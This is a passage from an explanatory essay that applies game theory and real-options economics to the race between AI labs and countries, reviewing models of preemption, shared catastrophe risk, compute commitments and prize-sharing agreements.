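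Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring decisive power, which they define as enough of an advantage to take control over others. A country whose system is only slightly better than a rival's might not have that much of an advantage. Rivals could steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the most determined state attackers. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centers. If AI started improving itself quickly, the leader might lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

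Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument for racing as a choice between two countries that can each race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, since it gets 3 points either way.

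This conclusion depends on an exact tie. If being the only one to race were worth 3.1, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take the ranking of the outcomes seriously and not the numbers, but the two sides disagree about the ranking. Even in the revised version, a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

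Arriving first can be worthwhile for a company even if it brings far less than world domination, but the company's lead may be short. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans counted about half a dozen organizations that had roughly equal frontier models in early 2026 and were overtaking each other every few weeks. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT Sloan, doubts that generative AI has overturned the usual rules of competition and expects dominant firms to keep control of critical infrastructure. If most of the profit goes to whoever owns that infrastructure, being first to build the technology could be worth little even if the technology itself is worth a great deal.

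Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's scenario, asking how much labs would have to care about winning to finish in its 18 months. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk explain why a lab would give up 0.0075 of that reduction to save a month, so the desire to win has to explain the rest. Yet the fitted model is far from winner-take-all. A lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55% of the time and each rival about 22%, so with a prize of $100bn, the leader's expected winnings are about $33bn more than either rival's.

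## Allowing for uncertain returns and limited finance

The examples so far give the technology a known value of $100bn, but nobody knows what an AI system will earn until people use it, and estimates keep changing. A lab that invests today gives up the chance to wait and see whether the estimate rises or falls. Economists call this chance a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something.

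Suppose it is year 4, the invented project costs $62.5bn, and its cost has stopped falling. Within a year, the lab will learn whether the prize is worth $150bn or $50bn, which are equally likely. If it invests now, its expected profit is $37.5bn. If it waits, it can invest only if the prize turns out to be worth $150bn, for a profit of $87.5bn. The chance of that is one half, so the expected profit from waiting, discounted for a year, is $39.6bn. Waiting is slightly better because the lab avoids paying $62.5bn for a prize worth $50bn.

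Now suppose the cost halves during the year as usual, to $31.25bn, and the lab must then decide. Investing is profitable even if the prize is only $50bn, so the lab will invest whatever it learns. Waiting is worth $62.2bn, but the whole improvement comes from the lower cost, because the news can't change the decision.

### How far value must exceed cost

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) works out when a single investor should invest. One of its examples is a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands. A government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal but not a decision to build it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. McDonald and Siegel find that under reasonable assumptions the benefits may have to be twice the costs.

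In the model, the project's value changes randomly over time. Its volatility, σ, measures the typical size of a year's percentage change. At 40% volatility, a project valued at $100bn today has a two-in-three chance of being valued at between about $62bn and $138bn a year later.

The decision depends only on the ratio of the value V to the cost C. While the lab waits, the opportunity pays no income, so its own value must grow at the discount rate r on average. That value has the form A × C × (V/C)^b, where A and b are constants. The falling cost makes it grow at g(b − 1) a year, and the random changes in V add ½σ²b(b − 1) on average. The positive number b therefore solves

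½σ²b(b − 1) + g(b − 1) = r.

The lab does best to invest when

V/C = b / (b − 1).

If the prize is certain, b is 1 + r/g, or 1.144 in the running example, and the ratio is 7.9, the same as at the solo date. At 40% volatility, b falls to 1.128 and the ratio rises to 8.8. At 80%, b is 1.096 and the ratio is 11.4. The table gives the ratio for other rates of cost decline, with r still at 10%.

| Cost of the project | Certain prize | 40% volatility | 80% volatility |
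|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Halves every two years | 4.5 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Halves every year | 7.9 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Falls at Epoch AI's central rate (g = 1.40) | 15.0 | 15.9 | 18.4 |

When costs fall this fast, the decline is most of the reason to wait. If the estimate happens to stay at $100bn, 40% volatility delays the lab's entry by only eight weeks, and 80% by about six months. The lab would therefore make a much smaller mistake by ignoring uncertainty than by ignoring falling costs.

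Uncertainty also makes the opportunity more valuable, because the lab gains from good news and does not have to invest after bad news. The project is worth $46.5bn today if the prize is certain, $50.0bn at 40% volatility and $58.0bn at 80%.

Some risks are a reason to invest sooner. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value could suddenly drop to zero, for example because somebody else introduces a better product. This has the same effect on the decision as adding the yearly risk to the discount rate. If the hypothetical project faced a 20% yearly risk of becoming worthless before the lab invested, but no other uncertainty, the lab should invest after 5.0 years instead of 6.3.

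### Why a rival may remove the option or strengthen it

In the winner-take-all race, a lab can't wait to learn more about the prize, because its rival could take all of it first. One lab therefore enters as soon as the prize is worth the cost, however volatile the prize is. With the softer prize, where a lab earns $10bn a year alone and $4bn a year once both have the technology, the option to wait keeps some of its value. The dates below assume that the estimates happen to stay at their starting values.

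| Volatility | Lab without a rival (years) | First entry, winner-take-all (years) | First entry, softer prize (years) | Second entry, softer prize (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 |

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, shows that two firms may delay investing even when the winner takes everything. In the model, a firm that pays for a research project may succeed at any moment, with a constant chance per year, so the firm that starts first can still lose.

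In one outcome, the firms fear preemption and start one after the other, both earlier than is best for them. In the other, they wait and start together, even later than a firm without a rival would. A firm that starts first gets a temporary advantage, but it also makes its rival's option to wait less valuable, so the rival responds sooner. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack because the first to break away will start the sprint.

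Suppose research on the invented project takes a year on average and the prize stays at $100bn. If the labs race, one starts after 3.7 years and the other after 5.1, and each expects a profit worth $2.7bn today. If they wait for each other, Weeds's equations imply that they start together after 7.4 years and expect $19.9bn each. A lab without a rival would start after 6.4 years. A lab that broke away from the joint plan would expect less than $16bn even if it chose the best moment, so neither lab has a reason to.

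Whether the labs wait or race depends on how much starting first determines who wins. In this example, both labs can wait if research takes more than about 15 weeks on average. If it is faster, the first to start will probably finish before its rival can respond, so they race. Greater uncertainty about the prize makes it easier for both to wait, lowering the threshold to about seven and a half weeks at 40% volatility and two weeks at 80%.

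The race is also still an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Weeds assumes that a firm's chance of success doesn't improve with experience, and notes that if it did, the leader's advantage would last and preemption would be stronger. AI labs learn from their experiments, so the example probably overstates how easily they could wait for each other.

Huisman and Kort (1999) add uncertainty to Fudenberg and Tirole's model in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*. They find that some pairs of firms always preempt each other and some always invest together. In a third case, firms race when uncertainty is low but do best to wait together when it is high.

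The two labs that already sell an older system illustrate that case. With a constant project cost, they could wait together only if the only lab with the new system would earn less than $5.7bn a year at 10% volatility, or $6.1bn at 80%. Labs that could earn $5.9bn alone would therefore race at 10% volatility but could wait at 80%. If the cost halves every year, the limit is about $6.2bn whatever the volatility, because the falling cost gives both labs a strong reason to wait.

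Huisman and Kort also find that a firm threatened with preemption may invest in a project it expects to lose money on. The two labs that feared each other had a similar reason to pay $150bn for a $100bn prize.

More uncertainty can even bring the first investment forward. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) studies technologies that become more useful as more firms adopt them, such as early websites. When that benefit is large, a little uncertainty can make the leader adopt sooner, because a leader that fears preemption can't choose its own best date.

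Firms can also learn from each other's investments. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019), the follower sees whether the leader's technology is highly profitable and can copy it at a lower cost. Firms then race only when market demand is within certain ranges and are otherwise reluctant to go first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) finds that a similar conflict between waiting to learn and going first produces either preemption or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to take the risk. A lab has the same reason to wait if it expects to learn from a rival's expensive training run whether larger models are worth the money.

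### Ordering computing capacity years ahead

Labs have to order much of their computing capacity before they know how much they will need. A lab's entry date is therefore the day it signs a contract it can't leave, even if the chips arrive two years later. At 40% volatility, a prize now estimated at $100bn has a two-in-three chance of being worth between about $48bn and $150bn after two years. The chips also lose value as better ones appear, so reselling them may not recover what the lab spent.

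In February 2026, Dario Amodei explained how this affects Anthropic's orders. According to Fortune (2026), he said its revenue had grown tenfold a year and that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years. If the growth continued, revenue could pass $1tn by the time a new data center was ready. But if Anthropic bought that much computing and revenue reached only $800bn, "no hedge on Earth" could save it from bankruptcy. When the interviewer suggested a competitor might buy a trillion dollars' worth, Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

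Anthropic has nevertheless committed a great deal of money. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing at face value, counting some deals at their upper limits, and arrives at $730.4bn for OpenAI and $671.5bn for Anthropic. Of Anthropic's total, $441.7bn is non-cancelable, although the company can leave some of those contracts if the supplier seriously breaks the terms. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of its total is sunk.

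An exit clause preserves part of the option. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25bn a month until May 2029, or up to $45bn in all, according to the investment site inter.capital. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75bn at any time. But SpaceX could also leave when computing is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers. (An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.) If demand slows, Anthropic's costs won't fall with its revenue.

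### When a lab can't raise the money

Limited finance can delay a race. In the winner-take-all race, a lab that can raise only $20bn has the same effect as one whose prize gap is $20bn, so a rival with plenty of money can wait 5.6 years.

If neither lab can raise more than $50bn, neither can enter for 4.3 years. A lab that enters at that point and wins makes a profit of $50bn, whereas it would have made no profit in a race without the funding limit. Cautious lenders can therefore keep both labs from wasting money, provided only one of them invests. If both invest on that day with equal chances of winning, each has an expected profit of zero.

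Racing also makes a lab more likely to fail if revenue comes late. If the prize is an income of $10bn a year, a lab that borrows $100bn at 10% to enter at 3.3 years needs all of that income to pay the interest, and any shortfall adds to its debt. A lab that borrows $12.6bn on its solo date owes about $1.3bn a year in interest, so it could survive on about an eighth of the expected income.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131bn on hand when it filed, and positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026. The cash on hand would cover less than a third of its non-cancelable contracts. Those payments are due over several years, so the company isn't in immediate danger, but it depends on future revenue or new investors to meet them.

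When technology shares fell in late 2026, Nvidia's shares lost about 29% of their value in the month to November 17, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026). A one-month fall that large would be very unusual at 40% yearly volatility but much less so at 80%. A chipmaker's shares are an imperfect guide to the value of winning an AI race, but they suggest that 80% isn't extreme.

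Duprey also reports Sam Altman's warning that many AI hardware suppliers are planning around the same few buyers. If one large lab can't pay, its suppliers may be left with capacity they built for it. Other labs could then buy that capacity cheaply, so a lab may benefit from waiting in case a rival runs into financial trouble.

### What the spending can tell us

A lab may order early because it fears a rival, expects high returns, or can raise money cheaply. OpenAI's plans fit more than one of these motives. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600bn on computing, then raised that to $856bn in a July presentation. Over the same period, its forecast of how much cash it would use up fell to $278bn. If the forecasts cover the same years and other costs haven't fallen much, OpenAI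 must also expect a large increase in revenue. That suggests it expects high returns, though a company seeking investors has a reason to be optimistic, and OpenAI could also have raised its target because it fears rivals.

Anthropic gives investors a reason that sounds more like preemption. Mowshowitz takes its S-1 to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. But companies use these filings to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so we can't tell from the statement how much less Anthropic would buy without rivals.

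Suppliers sometimes finance their customers' purchases. Inter.capital reports that in April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25bn more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's computing services over ten years. Without that investment, Anthropic might have ordered less or later. Amazon may have invested to get larger or earlier orders, because it expects high returns, or both, and we can't tell from the deal alone.

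The best evidence would come from how labs change their orders when only one condition changes. If a lab orders less after a rival drops out, and its own revenue forecast hasn't changed, preemption was one reason for its earlier orders. If finance becomes more expensive and only the labs that need outside money cut back, cheap finance had been increasing their orders. If labs with plenty of cash also cut back, they have probably lowered their estimates of what AI will earn.

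The share-price fall is an imperfect test because it may have both made finance more expensive and lowered expected returns. Labs also have to keep paying under contracts they can't cancel, so total spending may stay high long after their plans have changed. New orders, and especially their terms, would be better evidence of those plans. A lab unsure about demand should pay extra for the right to cancel, while a lab trying to deter a rival may prefer a commitment it can't escape. But a firm contract doesn't necessarily show that a lab wants to deter a rival, since suppliers may insist on one before they build a data center.

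Early orders alone don't prove that labs are racing. At 40% volatility, a lab with no rival that expected costs to keep halving every year would wait until the prize was worth about nine times the cost. If it expected costs to stay flat, as a buyer might have during the chip shortage of 2026, it would invest at 2.4 times. To tell whether a lab is racing, an observer therefore needs to know what price the lab expected to pay if it waited.

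## Adding a danger that falls on everyone

Suppose the invented system works as planned 80% of the time and causes a catastrophe otherwise. A working system earns its builder $125bn, so the expected prize is still $100bn. A catastrophe costs each lab $600bn, whichever lab built the system, so each faces an expected loss of $120bn if either builds it. The builder therefore expects to lose $20bn even before paying for the project, and its rival expects to lose $120bn. If neither builds, neither gains or loses money.

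A lab without a rival would never invest. But the prize gap is still −20 − (−120), or $100bn, so a lab that is sure its rival will enter still enters at 3.3 years. It pays $100bn, and both labs end up $120bn worse off on that date, a loss worth $86.1bn today. The founders who started a lab out of fear were in the same position, but here both labs are, even if neither thinks the other careless.

### Why a larger catastrophe might deter nobody

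Tan derives this result for two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, V the prize if it is, D the loss to each player if it isn't, and I the cost. If the loser of the race gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is. In the invented race, where πV is $100bn, raising the cost of a catastrophe from $600bn to $6,000bn would leave the entry date at 3.3 years.

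A player that compared deploying with doing nothing would apply a stricter condition and deploy only if πV exceeded I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between the two conditions the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger catastrophe widens the region. Somebody deciding for both players would count the loss to each and wait even longer.

The table applies these conditions to the invented project.

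| Expected loss to each lab ($bn) | First entry if the rival will go anyway (years) | Winner stops losing overall (years) | Both labs together stop losing (years) | Solo date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 4.6 | Never | 7.6 |
| 120 | 3.3 | Never | Never | Never |

The danger makes a lab without rivals wait longer, or forever, but has no effect on the date of the race.

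The race can even speed up if each lab thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose each lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it builds the system and 30% if its rival does. The prize gap is then $160bn, and the first entry comes at 2.6 years. If an accident convinced both labs that a catastrophe would cost twice as much, the gap would grow to $220bn and the first entry would come at 2.2 years. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident that people survive, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs, such as making whoever deploys liable or giving the loser a share of the prize.

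Tan's conditions compare payoffs at a single moment. In the model, the chance of a safe system rises with time spent on safety research, but Tan leaves the best deployment date to later work. The result therefore shows whether a player would rather lead or follow on a given day, but gives little insight into how long two cautious players might wait.

### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will take a dangerous technology. Both firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. If both stop before a disaster strikes, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

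A firm that keeps developing for a little longer raises its future profits but risks losing all of them. It should stop when the hazard rate reaches the rate at which further development would raise those profits. If further development raises profits by 30% a year, for example, the firm should continue only while the hazard is below 30% a year.

The gain from continuing depends on the rival, so Fudenberg and Koh calculate an upper and a lower limit on how far the firms develop before stopping. The upper limit is the point at which an imaginary firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always believed the rival was about to stop. This firm overestimates the gain from continuing. Real firms stop by that point too, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue alone. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made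 no progress. A rival's progress makes further development at least as valuable in percentage terms, so competing firms go at least that far.

In one example, a firm's prize grows by 30% a year as its technology improves, and winning customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The formulas imply that development ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years. If the firms shared the market equally whatever they did, they would stop after one year, so competition makes them continue for longer, but not indefinitely.

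A higher hazard makes the labs stop sooner. If the hazard started at 40% a year instead of 20%, development would end after 0.9 to 1.7 years. This contradicts Tan's conclusion that a greater danger changes nothing.

### Would the rival really go?

The two models disagree because Tan takes the rival's decision as given. A follower in Tan's model is a player whose rival has already deployed, so neither payoff covers the case where nobody deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way and that the other side accelerates by default.

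Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on that assumption. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero, and a larger disaster then does deter a strike. Setting the value of waiting to zero in the AI race gives the same formula. In the invented example, a lab would build only if $100bn exceeded the cost of the project plus $120bn, which never happens. Tan also cites a 2025 paper for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the choice before a race begins and finds that both sides can hold back once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, as it does in the example.

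Now suppose that either lab in the invented race can drop out permanently, in full view of the other. If one drops out in the first 3.3 years, the other would lose at least $20bn by building alone, so it never builds. The lab that dropped out loses nothing, whereas it would have lost $86.1bn in the race. Each lab can therefore end the race by itself, and the outcome in which each expects the other to build is no longer an equilibrium. Neither lab would enter before 3.3 years, so a lab has that long to drop out and convince its rival that it has done so.

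Dropping out can help a lab even when the danger is too small to stop a lone lab from building. If the expected loss is $60bn, the remaining lab builds after 7.6 years instead of 3.3. The lab that left loses $28.0bn in today's money, which is less than the $43.0bn each would lose in the race. But the lab that stayed gains $16.3bn, so each would much rather be the one that stays.

Real labs would struggle to drop out permanently, because a company that sells its chips can buy new ones. If a lab can only hold back and may later change its mind, racing and waiting are both equilibria. Suppose both labs have waited until year 5, when the project costs $31.25bn, and each must now make a final decision about whether to build. If both try to build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first lab pays. The table gives one lab's expected result in billions of dollars, valued in year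 5.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Lab builds | −85.6 | −51.3 |
| Lab holds back | −120 | 0 |

Each lab should build if it expects its rival to build and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each lab would do better to build no matter what its rival did.

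When a lab is unsure whether its rival will build, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With these figures, a lab should build in year 5 only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to build. If the expected loss were $1,000bn instead of $120bn, the threshold would be 96%. Tan's result is the special case in which the lab is certain.

As the project gets cheaper, each lab needs more trust in its rival to hold back. By year 10 the project costs less than $1bn, and a lab with an expected loss of $120bn should build if it sees a 30% chance that its rival will. Two labs that trusted each other enough to wait in year 5 might not in year 10, even if only the cost had changed.

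*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares this situation to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn down the whole house, so a tenant whose neighbor lights candles might as well light some too. Conitzer finds it odd that anybody would end up in this position, since not lighting candles is the natural starting point. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles without harm, and they carried on when only large ones were for sale. AI labs may likewise have become used to everyone pressing ahead when systems were weaker.

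In the candle story, a second builder adds no danger. Conitzer considers what happens when it does. Each player gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and each start does some expected damage to both players. If the damages add up and each is three quarters, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each is one and a half, a player should hold back even when its rival goes ahead. Conitzer gets a stag hunt at the higher damage level by assuming that two starts are no more dangerous than one, for instance because every such process ends in disaster or none does. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. Partial overlap between the damages still gives a stag hunt if the second start adds less than 1 in damage.

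The same assumption matters for Tan's result. Suppose the loser in the invented race could earn another $100bn by building a second system, but that system added its own expected loss of $120bn. The loser would not build it, even if building it cost nothing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar coordination game between countries when a catastrophe would be worse for them than losing a geopolitical contest. Both would rather pause, but each fears pausing alone.

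Observers can't easily tell from the labs' behavior which model is right. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, and takes this as consistent with the cancellation result. But labs in a stag hunt would also speed up if each expected the others to keep racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more generally that people can be racing even if going fast isn't in their interest. Grace imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that a rival will get its horse inside first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't prove that it is wise. Grace worries that belief in the race also discourages people from trying to coordinate, because they assume that the other side will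 never stop.

### Slow news and low trust

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. A firm that stops first then falls behind while its rival continues, and it is still exposed to the disaster until the rival learns of the stop. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and an equilibrium exists in which both continue until disaster strikes.

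In the main example, a firm's profit grows at 50% a year with its own technology and shrinks at 25% a year with its rival's, and the hazard is 100% a year while either firm continues. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. This limit is so long because racing is so destructive. The expected value of racing is only about 1.2 years of current profits, compared with ten years' worth if both firms stop at once. With a hazard of 60% a year, the limit falls to seven years.

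The problem is milder when news travels fast. Each firm would like the other to stop first, because it can gain a slight lead before it learns that the other has stopped and does the same. The firms may therefore continue past the upper limit that applies when each sees immediately whether the other has stopped. If news is fast enough, they overshoot by a time roughly proportional to the average delay, because a firm gains little from a short lead and loses a lot if both continue.

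Distrust is harder to overcome. When each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger, Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of trust. The outcomes below use the figures above and an average delay of two years.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
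| Above 17% | Both may stop at once, and the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

That upper limit is loose just above the threshold. If each firm gives the other a 20% chance of being willing to stop, the limit is about 71%, but with a 50% chance it is 4.4%. The thresholds in the table are low because the danger in the example is extreme. A milder danger would leave more to gain from racing, so firms would need to trust each other more before they would stop.

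A modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an arrangement that worked when firms were slow to learn whether a rival had stopped. Suppose two firms each see an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can stop at a date each expects of the other. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

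All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. If an advanced system stays dangerous after the firms stop improving it, stopping doesn't protect them from the risk they have already created. Fudenberg and Koh show that whether firms stop then depends on how fast the hazard is rising, not how high it is. In the earlier example, where profits grow at 80% a year for two equally advanced firms, the upper limit disappears. A high but steady hazard won't stop firms from racing, because they have little future left to protect. The analysis therefore depends on whether the main danger comes from training the next system or from having the present one.

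They also assume that stopping is permanent. If a firm can restart, its threat to do so can persuade its rival to stop early, but the threat can also keep both firms racing longer than they otherwise would. Fudenberg and Koh study that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### Letting somebody else try it first

A firm may also wait because it hopes to learn from its rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A release shows for certain whether a system is safe, while a private test may miss the danger. If the system proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. The first firm to release keeps more than half of the market later. The two systems may share flaws because they are built in similar ways.

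This can make firms too cautious. Suppose the $100bn prize comes in two equal halves, one in a trial period and one afterwards. There is a 50% chance that both labs' systems share a fatal flaw that private tests can't find, and a lab that releases a flawed system alone pays $90bn. (This leaves out discounting and the cost of the project.) A lab that goes first expects to lose $20bn in the trial period. If the system is safe, it then keeps 60% of the market, which adds $15bn on average. Overall it expects to lose $5bn, while a lab that waits for the result expects to gain $10bn. So neither goes first, even though a trial would earn the two labs an average of $5bn in total.

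With better tests and lower liability, the same labs release too early. Suppose a private test would find any flaw and the liability is $52bn. If both labs test first, each expects $12.5bn. But if only one tests first, the lab that releases at once loses only $1bn on average in the trial period and gains the larger share afterwards, for a total of $14bn. The lab that tests gets $10bn, and would get $12bn by releasing at once too. Both therefore release untested systems and get $12bn each, less than if both had tested first.

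Choi and colleagues find that, for a given advantage to releasing first, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At low risk, firms release too soon. As the risk rises, they begin to wait for each other to run the experiment, and when it is high enough, no firm would release early even if they cooperated. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firm that goes first can expect to take customers from a real competitor.

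Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to do so, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to a fear of missing out. The situation resembles the stag hunt in the invented race, except that here the firms can also learn from a release.

This may not apply well to the worst dangers, since Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm. Their model fits a system that gives bad medical advice better than one that escapes human control. A lab benefits from a rival's trial only if it survives the trial, so waiting for a rival to go first gives no protection against the second kind of system, as in Tan's model.

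### How much safety a lab gives up, and how many labs there are

The study of shared danger in AI races goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice*. In its model, each team has some level of ability and gives up some speed for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, a form of the prize gap measured as the share of the prize's value that a team loses if a rival wins safely instead.

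Suppose a team is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival on a scale where full safety would lower a team's score by 1. If enmity is at its maximum, the second team would rather risk disaster than lose. The leader can then keep only 0.3 of full safety, because with any more the second team could overtake it by dropping nearly all of its own, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is half as large, the leader can keep 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Two evenly matched teams keep no safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: being first may bring little advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firm depends on.

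Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities, but in *Racing to Ruin*, seeing the other firm clearly usually helps. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other stop and respond by stopping too.

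*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan makes the same argument, but here it depends on market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below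 the critical size, when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they spend some of the money on safety.

Waiting also becomes harder in the invented race as the number of labs grows. In year 5, a lab with one rival should wait unless it thinks the rival has a more than 60% chance of building. If it has two rivals who decide independently, a 38% chance for each is enough to make it build. With four, 22% is enough. A lab could therefore think each rival will probably wait and still conclude that it should build.

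Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the desire to win and how much from each lab counting only its own part of the harm. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if they all follow the same rule on research. The share of the difference due to each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the desire to win accounts for 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the desire to win accounts for 44%, and the harm that labs don't count becomes the larger cause.

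Gan's results on the number of labs are less clear-cut than those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, each lab races harder as others join. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each may slow down because the danger is greater. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because the extra labs add more danger than the slower pace removes.

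## Checking whether an agreement to wait would hold

If two labs racing for a single $100bn prize agreed to wait, they could save all the profit that the race destroys. One of them would invest after 6.3 years, when the project costs $12.6bn, for a profit worth $46.5bn today. If each lab had an even chance of being the investor, each could expect about $23bn, compared with nothing in the race.

The agreement would not hold by itself. A lab that invested just before the agreed date would take the whole $46.5bn. Cheating pays long before that, because from 3.9 years onwards a lab would earn more than $23bn by investing immediately. Each lab knows this about the other and has a reason to move first, so the entry date falls to 3.3 years.

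Rivals in ordinary markets can often keep an agreement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. For example, a shop that undercuts a cartel's price this month may face a price war next month. This threat doesn't work between the labs because there is only one prize, and once a lab has cheated and won it, the other lab has no way to punish it. An agreement to wait therefore needs either a smaller reward for winning or a contest that continues after a lab cheats.

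### Sharing the prize

Suppose a contract gives the loser a share s of the prize, while the winner pays the whole cost. The winner gets (1 − s)V − C and the loser gets sV. Leading becomes better than following when the cost falls below the prize gap, which is now

(1 − 2s)V.

The labs will enter on the solo date if this equals the cost on that date, rV / (r + g). Solving for s gives

s = g / (2(r + g)).

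With r = 0.10 and g = 0.693, the loser's share is about 44%, or $43.7bn. The winner keeps $56.3bn and pays $12.6bn, which also leaves it with $43.7bn. Each lab prefers to follow for the first 6.3 years and to lead after that, so neither has to promise to wait.

| Loser's share of the prize | First entry (years) | Value to each lab today ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 13.3 |
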